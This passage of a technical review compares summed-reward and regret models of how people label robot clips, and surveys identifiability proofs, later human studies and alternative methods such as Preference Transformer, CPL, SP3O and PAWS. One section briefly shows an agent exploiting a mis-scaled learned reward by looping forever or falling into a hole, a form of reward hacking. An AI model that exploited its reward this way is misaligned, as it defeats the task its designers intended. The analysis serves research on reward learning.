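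With about 180 or more human comparisons, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies earned slightly more in nearly every case. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. Knox and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same point values, where the regret model did better with some amounts of data and about as well with others. So in this game, using the less accurate model of people mostly meant needing more labels, provided the data included the second batch.

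### What unlimited labels could reveal

More labels don't always solve the problem. Suppose a preference model generates unlimited labels for every pair of clips of a given length. Knox and colleagues call the model identifiable if every reward that fits those labels as well as possible has the same best policies as the true reward.

They proved that the regret model is identifiable. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips are exactly those with only optimal actions. A learned reward that reproduces all the labels must rank the same clips highest, so it makes the same actions optimal.

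They also proved that the summed-reward model isn't identifiable when the labeller never makes mistakes. One of their counterexamples involves no chance and uses one-step clips. Suppose a robot can leave a building directly through a hatch, or step into the next room and leave from there. Using the hatch carries a 10-point penalty, and every other step carries the same ordinary penalty. The table compares two possible rewards.

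| | Ordinary step costs 4 | Ordinary step costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Return from using the hatch | −10 | −10 |
| Return from going through the next room | −8 | −12 |
| Best choice | Next room | Hatch |
| Preferred clip, judging by the sum | Stepping into the next room | Stepping into the next room |
| Preferred clip, judging by regret | Stepping into the next room | Using the hatch |

Under both rewards, a labeller who judges by the sum prefers any ordinary step to the hatch and considers all ordinary steps equal. Because the labels are identical, no number of them is enough to learn which way out is better. A labeller who judges by regret gives different labels under the two rewards, and the best choice can be learned from them.

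Mistakes would help the summed-reward model distinguish the two cases. If the labeller errs as the logistic curve predicts, they'll wrongly prefer the hatch in about 0.25% of comparisons when an ordinary step has a reward of −4, and in about 1.8% when it has a reward of −6. With enough labels, the error rate shows how far apart the rewards of the hatch and the step are, and so which of the two step rewards is correct. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable to rely on mistakes this way, because it works only if they follow the assumed curve precisely. Occasionally pressing the wrong key would make the rewards look closer together than they are.

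Even if people's mistakes follow the logistic model exactly, their choices reveal only the differences between rewards, not a constant added to all of them. Knox and colleagues count this as a second failure of identifiability. The third is that one-step clips give no information about the discount factor.

These worst-case results prove that the summed-reward model fails in some tasks, but not that it fails in most. With 3,000 simulated comparisons, it produced near-optimal policies in 91 of the 100 random tasks. The guarantee for regret also holds only if labellers judge by regret.

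### How far the result applies

The human evidence comes from one small map where moves always had the same effect, and participants knew exactly what everything was worth. The researchers needed known rewards to calculate either score, but labellers watching a robot usually have only a rough description of the goal. The clips were also only three moves long, much shorter than those in the 2017 experiments. The simulated results for 20-step clips suggest that the choice between the models may matter less for long clips, but the study didn't ask participants to compare long clips.

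The regret model also assumes that people can recognize optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best route was hard to find from most cells. Regret still predicted the choices fairly well, so people don't need to calculate it exactly for the model to work. The assumption is less plausible for a robot with many joints, where a labeller may have no idea what the best movement would be.

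*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a person's mistaken beliefs could mislead a system that learns with the regret model. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that leaving the left edge of the grid brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. They'll prefer clips where the robot moves left. A learner that knows how the grid works, and assumes the person does too, will conclude that something valuable is on the left.

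Marklund and Van Roy instead propose the "bootstrapped return", which adds the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong, to the sum of the clip's rewards. The learner fits the reward and the estimate separately, so in the example it can attribute the preference for moving left to a mistaken belief about the grid. They prove that under certain assumptions this recovers a reward that matches the person's goals. *SP3O* (2026) also proposes a model between the sum and regret, which requires people to understand only what the policy they are evaluating would do.

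The 2022 data give these ideas some support, because people gave the end of a clip nearly as much weight as its rewards. But the bootstrapped return ignores the value of the start state, which the participants seemed to partly account for. Marklund and Van Roy also cite the 2017 experiments as evidence that people's choices reflect expected future rewards, because the learned rewards there seemed to anticipate later ones. But the labels behind those rewards came from the scripted teacher, which compared only sums, so they aren't evidence of how people choose.

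The way participants learned the game may also have influenced their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that the first experiment in their later study, where some groups saw each clip's sum or regret, taught the game in the same way as the 2022 study. In that experiment, the practice rounds showed everyone their score, the best score still possible, and the "opportunity cost" of their moves, which is regret. If the 2022 participants saw these numbers too, they had been introduced to regret before they compared any clips.

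### Later evidence from people

The control groups in that later study are the closest thing to a replication. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did in all four experiments. However, the first control group is probably not independent evidence, because it may well be largely the same data as in 2022. It had 50 people, 42 in its first stage and 8 in its second, and the second stage had 375 comparisons, the number implied by the 2022 totals.

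The other three groups had 29 new people in all, and regret's accuracy was 13 to 15 percentage points higher than the sum's. The clips mostly showed random moves, so the result can't be due to the researchers picking pairs on which the models disagree. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' appendix, the practice rounds for these groups showed only the score so far, which should have favoured the sum if anything. But according to the main text, these groups received the same training as the first experiment's participants, so the concern about opportunity cost isn't fully resolved.

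These groups also tested only part of the regret model. Both clips in a pair began in the same state, so the start values cancelled. The results support the idea that people consider where a clip is heading, but they can't show whether people make allowances for a bad start. The 2022 comparisons remain the main evidence on that question.

In another control group of ten people, tunnels moved the van to random places, so a good decision could have a bad outcome. Regret predicted 65.9% of choices. A score that used the actual outcome, including the values of the start and end states, predicted 67.8%. The difference is too small to show whether people were judging decisions or results.

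Several members of the 2022 team also worked on the later study, and the tasks were nearly all versions of the same game. Other researchers have acted on the finding without repeating the test. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which Knox co-wrote, treats regret as the more accurate model and trains a policy from it directly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated comparisons of whole trajectories, partly to avoid assuming that people judge short segments by their summed reward.

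*Residual Reward Models*, by a different group and on a different kind of task, offers a small piece of evidence. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's total reward shown above it for use when the choice was unclear. In comparisons like one the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that earned more reward could still look clumsy or indirect. This is consistent with judging clips by the quality of the decisions. But the volunteers may have wanted something the task's reward didn't measure, and the paper doesn't calculate regret or report how often they preferred the lower total.

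## Why the sum remained the default

By 2022 there was evidence that regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward does, but later methods such as SENIOR and UBP2 still used the sum. Researchers have written little about why. Some explanations below come from their statements, and others are inferences from how they worked.

### The sum is easy to use

Convenience is the best-documented explanation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that the summed-reward model remains appealing because it simplifies learning a reward function and because so much research builds on it. *SP3O* describes the formula as useful for training a reward model, since it divides a segment's score among the steps. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use a network that scores single steps, so the same formula worked with TRPO in 2017, PEBBLE's replay buffer in 2021 and UBP2's planner in 2026.

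Regret is harder to use because the algorithm has to re-estimate state values whenever training changes the reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* judged existing regret-based algorithms unsuitable for tasks much more complex than the grid worlds where researchers had tested them. Until that paper appeared in 2023, researchers had no practical way to train a simulated robot with a regret model.

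These statements all date from after 2022, so they explain why researchers kept the sum once others had challenged it. Convenience probably also kept them from questioning it earlier, but this is an inference.

### Good results and scripted labels

The early results of Christiano and colleagues were good. There is no direct evidence that this success discouraged doubts about the formula, but *SP3O* still mentions the formula's practical success just before turning to the objections.

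McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out a weakness in this kind of evidence in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Researchers had mostly evaluated the agent that trained alongside the reward model, and seldom the learned reward itself. McKinney and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues had done more briefly in 2018. Using a simulated cheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling. When it trained for longer, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on the finished reward model ran worse. The researchers suspect that most of the clips then showed good running, which gave the reward model little information about how an untrained agent should improve.

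The labels in this experiment followed the summed-reward formula exactly, so the failures aren't evidence against the formula. But they show that an agent can do well even when its reward model fails to capture the task, so an agent's good performance was a poor test of the assumptions behind the reward model.

Scripted teachers weakened the check further because they label comparisons using the same summed reward that the learner assumes. Benchmarks such as B-Pref therefore could not expose a mismatch between that assumption and human judgments. Researchers used scripted teachers for speed, as both Ibarz and colleagues and Lee and colleagues say. It is an inference that scripted teachers hid the problem before 2022, but *Preference Transformer* later found that human and scripted labels often disagreed, and warned that tests with scripted teachers can mislead.

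### Copied formulas and shared code

The formula also spread by citation. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) introduces it as an intuition that a person's preference "could depend on the total reward summed over the trajectory". *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) drops the "could" and makes the probability of a preference depend exponentially on the total reward. Both cite the 2017 paper. McKinney and colleagues call the formula a widely used approximation and cite three earlier papers that used it, including the 2017 paper. These citations lead back to a system that worked rather than to a test of how people judge. The copying is documented, but we can only infer how it affected researchers' beliefs.

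Much of the research aimed to use fewer labels. *Preference Transformer* lists four approaches: pretraining, data augmentation, better exploration and meta-learning, in which a system uses earlier tasks to learn new ones faster. PEBBLE and SURF, for example, changed how a system collects and reuses labels but kept the equal-weight sum. *Preference Transformer* also suggests that methods may need so many labels partly because this sum describes human comparisons badly. If this hypothesis is right, researchers were working around a problem that the sum had helped to cause.

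Shared code offered few alternatives to the sum. B-Pref, as its paper describes it, lets users choose how the simulated teacher errs, but both of its learning methods fit a plain sum. The imitation library has settings for discounting and random answers, but these don't replace the sum with a different kind of score. Knox and colleagues released their human comparisons and code for the regret model with their 2022 study, but the code was written for a grid world. The sum was therefore the easiest choice for anyone starting from existing code, though nobody has shown that this slowed the search for alternatives.

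### The assumption was not hidden

Several researchers openly acknowledged that the sum was an assumption. Christiano and colleagues discussed discounting as an alternative to the plain sum, and the PEBBLE paper states the assumption in words. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues state it again and add that ignoring the teacher's biases could lead to poor inferences about what the teacher wants. McKinney and colleagues warn that methods that assume a model of human rationality may do badly when people's feedback doesn't match it.

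It is therefore more likely that researchers regarded the formula as a good enough approximation. Their warnings were also narrower than the later criticism, because they mostly described departures from the formula as irrationality, such as making mistakes or forgetting how a clip began. But a labeller can rationally prefer a robot heading for the goal to one heading away from it, even when the two clips have equal sums. Researchers who count every departure from the sum as an error will naturally try to make the learner more robust to errors, and they have little reason to ask whether the sum is the right score.

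### Why the wrong model can still work

There is also a technical explanation, which doesn't depend on researchers' habits. In 2023, Knox and colleagues asked what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward. In both cases a segment's score is a sum over its steps,

$$\sum_t g(s_t, a_t),$$

where *g* is whatever the network outputs. If labellers judge by summed reward, the best fit for *g* is the reward. If they judge by regret, it is the optimal advantage *A*\*, because a segment's regret is the negated sum of its optimal advantages. A researcher who trains a "reward model" on regret-based labels has therefore learned an approximate optimal advantage, and the agent will maximize its sum as if it were a reward.

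If the advantage is exact, this mistake doesn't change which policies are best. The proof has four steps:

1. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and any worse action has a negative one.
2. An agent that receives these advantages as rewards can therefore never earn a return above 0, and it earns exactly 0 by always choosing a best action. The state value under the new reward is 0 everywhere.
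3. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *A*\*(*s*, *a*) + γ · 0 = *A*\*(*s*, *a*).
4. The best action under the new reward is therefore the one with the highest advantage, which is also the best action under the true reward.

The discount factor multiplies zero in step 3, so its value doesn't matter when the agent learns from the advantage.

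The advantage can even be easier to learn from than the true reward. Suppose a robot in a corridor loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Under the true reward, a step towards the goal and a step away both earn −1, and the robot can tell which was better only from how long it takes to reach the goal. A step away wastes two moves, one out and one back, so its advantage is −2, while a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. If the robot receives these advantages as rewards, it can tell immediately which step was better.

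Adding information about future returns to a reward is called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues identified shaping based on the state value as especially helpful, and Knox and colleagues show that this shaping turns the true reward into the optimal advantage. They tested it on 100 random grid worlds, with advantages learned from 100,000 simulated labels. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantages.

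This also addresses the earlier worry that an agent would count a robot's fall twice if labellers took the coming fall into account. With exact advantages, only the decision that made the fall unavoidable gets a low score. Once the robot is on the floor, lying there may be the best it can do, and the best available action always scores 0. A labeller who judges by regret allows for a bad starting position as well as a bad ending, so the fall is counted only once.

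### Errors that make an agent avoid or seek the end

In practice the network learns only an approximation, and comparisons between equally long segments don't determine whether all its scores are too high or too low by a constant. Suppose the robot is three steps from the goal and next to a hole. If it falls in, it loses 10 points and the episode ends. It can lose as little as 3 points by walking to the goal, so falling in has an advantage of −7. The table shows what happens if the learned scores are off by a constant and the agent treats them as rewards.

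| Constant added | Step towards goal | Step away | Fall into hole | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −7 | Walks to the goal |
| +1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −5.5 | Walks back and forth for ever |
| −4 | −4 | −6 | −11 | Falls into the hole |

In the second row, a step away and a step back earn a total of 1 point, so the robot can collect unlimited reward by never finishing. In the third, the robot loses 12 points by walking to the goal and only 11 by going into the hole. Smaller errors would have done no harm in this example. An agent that picked the highest-scoring action at each step would reach the goal in all three cases, since a constant doesn't change which action scores highest.

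Knox and colleagues call a segment that starts and ends in the same state a loop. If some loop has a positive total reward, an agent that maximizes undiscounted reward will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, continuing forever would make the agent's reward fall without limit, so it will end the episode. They hypothesized that the total of the best loop determines whether treating the scores as rewards does better or worse than picking the highest-scoring action. For example, a positive loop should hurt performance when the agent ought to finish the task, but not when it ought to keep going.

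Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 grids of three to ten cells, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated labels per run. The two ways of using the scores gave different results in 75 runs, and 73 of those fitted the hypothesis. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. The mistake was therefore harmless in 93% of runs, though the grids were tiny. They could not say what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a designer can't tell in advance which way an agent will be biased.

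One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there, so that the best action always gets 0. On the 90 grids, this removed every difference between the two methods. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because it can do damage if people do judge by summed reward. In the corridor, where every move has a true reward of −1, the subtraction would make every move worth 0, so the robot would earn the same total whether or not it reached the goal.

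They prefer to treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every further step earns 0. Some training segments then run past the end of the episode, which helps the labels determine the level of the scores, as in the 2022 study. In 30 random grid worlds, including these segments moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Agents that used the scores as rewards did poorly without these segments, while agents that picked the highest-scoring action did about equally well with or without them.

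Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistaken assumption is "not ruinous" on average, which they say explains why many methods that use the sum have succeeded. But they warn readers not to trust it blindly, because the learned scores often contain an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode. They consider this especially important because training on human comparisons is the main safeguard for language models.

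The proof is sound, but it is less certain how much of the formula's success it explains. All the labels in the 2023 experiments came from a program that judged by regret. The people in the 2022 study adjusted for starting positions only about half as much as regret requires, so even an unlimited number of labels like theirs would not produce an exact advantage. The explanation also doesn't apply to agents trained on scripted labels, since those labels do follow summed reward. It is most relevant to agents trained on labels from people who were not told to judge by the sum, and nobody has checked whether the rewards those agents learned resemble advantages.

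### What the alternatives require

Four methods show what researchers gain and give up when they replace the plain sum.

| Method | Score of a segment | What it requires | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preference Transformer* (2023) | Weighted sum of rewards that can depend on earlier steps | Recent history for every reward | The researchers, with scripts in a separate test |
| *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) | Sum of the log-probabilities of the actions | A known discount factor, and labels that follow regret | Mostly scripts, with some human labels |
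| *SP3O* (2026) | Summed reward plus the return expected from the last step | New labels throughout training | Scripts only |
| PAWS (2026) | Sum of learned advantages | Segments of fairly even quality | Mostly scripts, with ten people on two tasks |

Preference Transformer scores a segment as Σ *w*ₜ*r̂*ₜ, where the weights *w*ₜ add up to 1. Each reward *r̂*ₜ can depend on everything in the segment up to step *t*, and each weight depends on the whole segment. The plain sum is the special case where each reward depends only on its own step and all steps count equally.

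The method helped most in mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way to a goal. Agents trained from human labels averaged 49 points with the method and 20 with the standard reward model, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Agents trained on the task's own reward averaged 59. A third model, whose rewards could depend on history but were weighted equally, averaged 24. This suggests that the weights mattered more than the dependence on history, although the networks also differed in design. On robot-arm tasks the gain was small, from an average success rate of 73% to 75%.

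Memory helped with a different goal, getting the Hopper robot to do two backflips in one jump. Hopper learned this after 300 human comparisons, but an agent with ordinary step rewards failed to learn it. The reward for the second flip has to depend on whether the robot has already done the first.

The drawback is that a single stored transition no longer contains enough information to calculate its reward, so the system has to supply a run of preceding steps each time. The system also uses the weights only while fitting the labels. The agent receives *r̂*ₜ without *w*ₜ, so it doesn't maximize the weighted score that was fitted to the labels.

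**Contrastive Preference Learning** does without a reward model. It uses a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The optimal policy π\* then satisfies

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where α sets the size of the bonus. A segment's summed advantage is therefore α times the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. The method puts this sum, with discounting, into the usual logistic curve and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Suppose α and the discount factor are both 1, and the policy gives the two actions in one segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in another 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.2 and 0.02, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first segment is 0.2/0.22, or 91%.

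This also solves the problem of the arbitrary constant. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so training can't raise them all together. But with limited data, many policies fit the labels equally well, and some favour actions that never appear in the data. The researchers added a term to discourage such policies. They also acknowledge that the discount factor would be hard to communicate to a human labeller, and that long segments take a lot of memory.

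The main experiments used 64-step segments from six robot-arm tasks. The method beat earlier methods on five of the six when the agent received exact positions and each segment appeared in one comparison. When the agent received images, the method performed about as well as P-IQL, which fits per-step scores with the standard formula and then uses them as rewards. However, it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and its networks were less than a quarter of the size.

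A program that estimated regret produced the labels for these tasks, so the tests favoured a regret-based method, just as earlier benchmarks favoured the sum. Results were mixed on four sets of human labels that the *Preference Transformer* team had collected. The new method scored 109 against Preference Transformer's 87 on one Hopper dataset, but 48 against 77 on one Walker dataset. The researchers suspect that the single person who labelled the Walker data followed planned rules instead of judging by regret. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) repeats the criticism of the sum and builds on this method.

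**SP3O** assumes that labellers add up the rewards in a segment and then estimate what the agent they are watching would earn from the last step onward. It has no reward model either. It collects many answers about each pair of segments and converts the share of votes into a difference in score. If 40 of 50 answers favour one segment, the difference is ln(40/10), or about 1.4. The policy then becomes more likely to repeat the actions in the preferred segment, in proportion to this difference.

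*SP3O* observes that nobody had given a theoretical justification for comparing segments instead of whole trajectories, and offers an analysis of how long they should be. If labellers can watch *N* steps in total and each segment has *L* steps, then with probability 1 − δ the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1},$$

where ν is the largest error a labeller makes about the future. Longer segments increase the first term, because labellers can compare fewer of them. They reduce the second, because the labeller's guess about the future is discounted more. The best length is therefore usually somewhere in between, and it should increase with the number of steps that labellers can watch. Simulations with the cheetah showed this pattern. In 2017, by contrast, Christiano and colleagues had chosen the clip length mainly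 by how long people took to answer.

With the longest episodes, SP3O beat three other methods in all three robot tasks, given the right segment length. None of those methods used a reward model, so the experiments don't show whether SP3O improves on the usual approach, which does. SP3O also needs a very large number of labels. With 1,000-step episodes and 20-step segments, the robot experiments used about 2,250 pairs per update. At 50 answers per pair and 100 updates, that is roughly 11 million simulated answers, compared with 700 human answers per robot task in 2017.

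**PAWS** fits a sum of step scores with the usual loss. Taranovic and colleagues call the scores advantages, but the loss would be the same if they called them rewards. What differs is how the policy learns from them. PAWS adds up the scores over a whole segment, and the policy then imitates every action in that segment with a weight of

$$\exp\big(A(\tau)/\lambda\big),$$

where *A*(τ) is the segment's total and λ controls how strongly the method favours the best segments. If one total is higher than another by 2λ, its segment counts about seven times as much. The method never needs to know which step deserved the credit.

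On ten robot-arm tasks with 500 scripted labels each, PAWS averaged 78% success, Preference Transformer 74%, P-IQL 71% and Contrastive Preference Learning 68%. When the researchers used the same kind of learned scores step by step, success fell to between 63% and 67%, depending on the network. The scripted labels came from an expert policy's log-probabilities, which is close to what Contrastive Preference Learning assumes, so assuming roughly the right model of the labeller was evidently not enough to make that method the best.

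PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, so it is less flexible than a reward for each step. Equal weighting works when a segment is consistently good or bad. The training data suited this because they came from four policies of different skill. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that the method would do less well if segments mixed good and bad actions.

They also tested most of these methods on the same human labels. Ten people who had not worked on the paper each compared 50 pairs of segments in two tasks, and the researchers trained one agent per person with each method. The table shows the average success rates.

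| Method | Button Press | Door Open |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the recorded behaviour | 45% | 74% |
| P-IQL | 53% | 64% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 48% | 56% |
| Preference Transformer | 55% | 77% |
| PAWS, simpler network | 56% | 86% |

On Button Press, the differences between the best methods were well within the margin of error. PAWS had a clear lead only on Door Open, where both P-IQL and Contrastive Preference Learning did worse than plain imitation. With only 50 labels per agent, replacing the sum with a regret-based score did not by itself produce a better agent.
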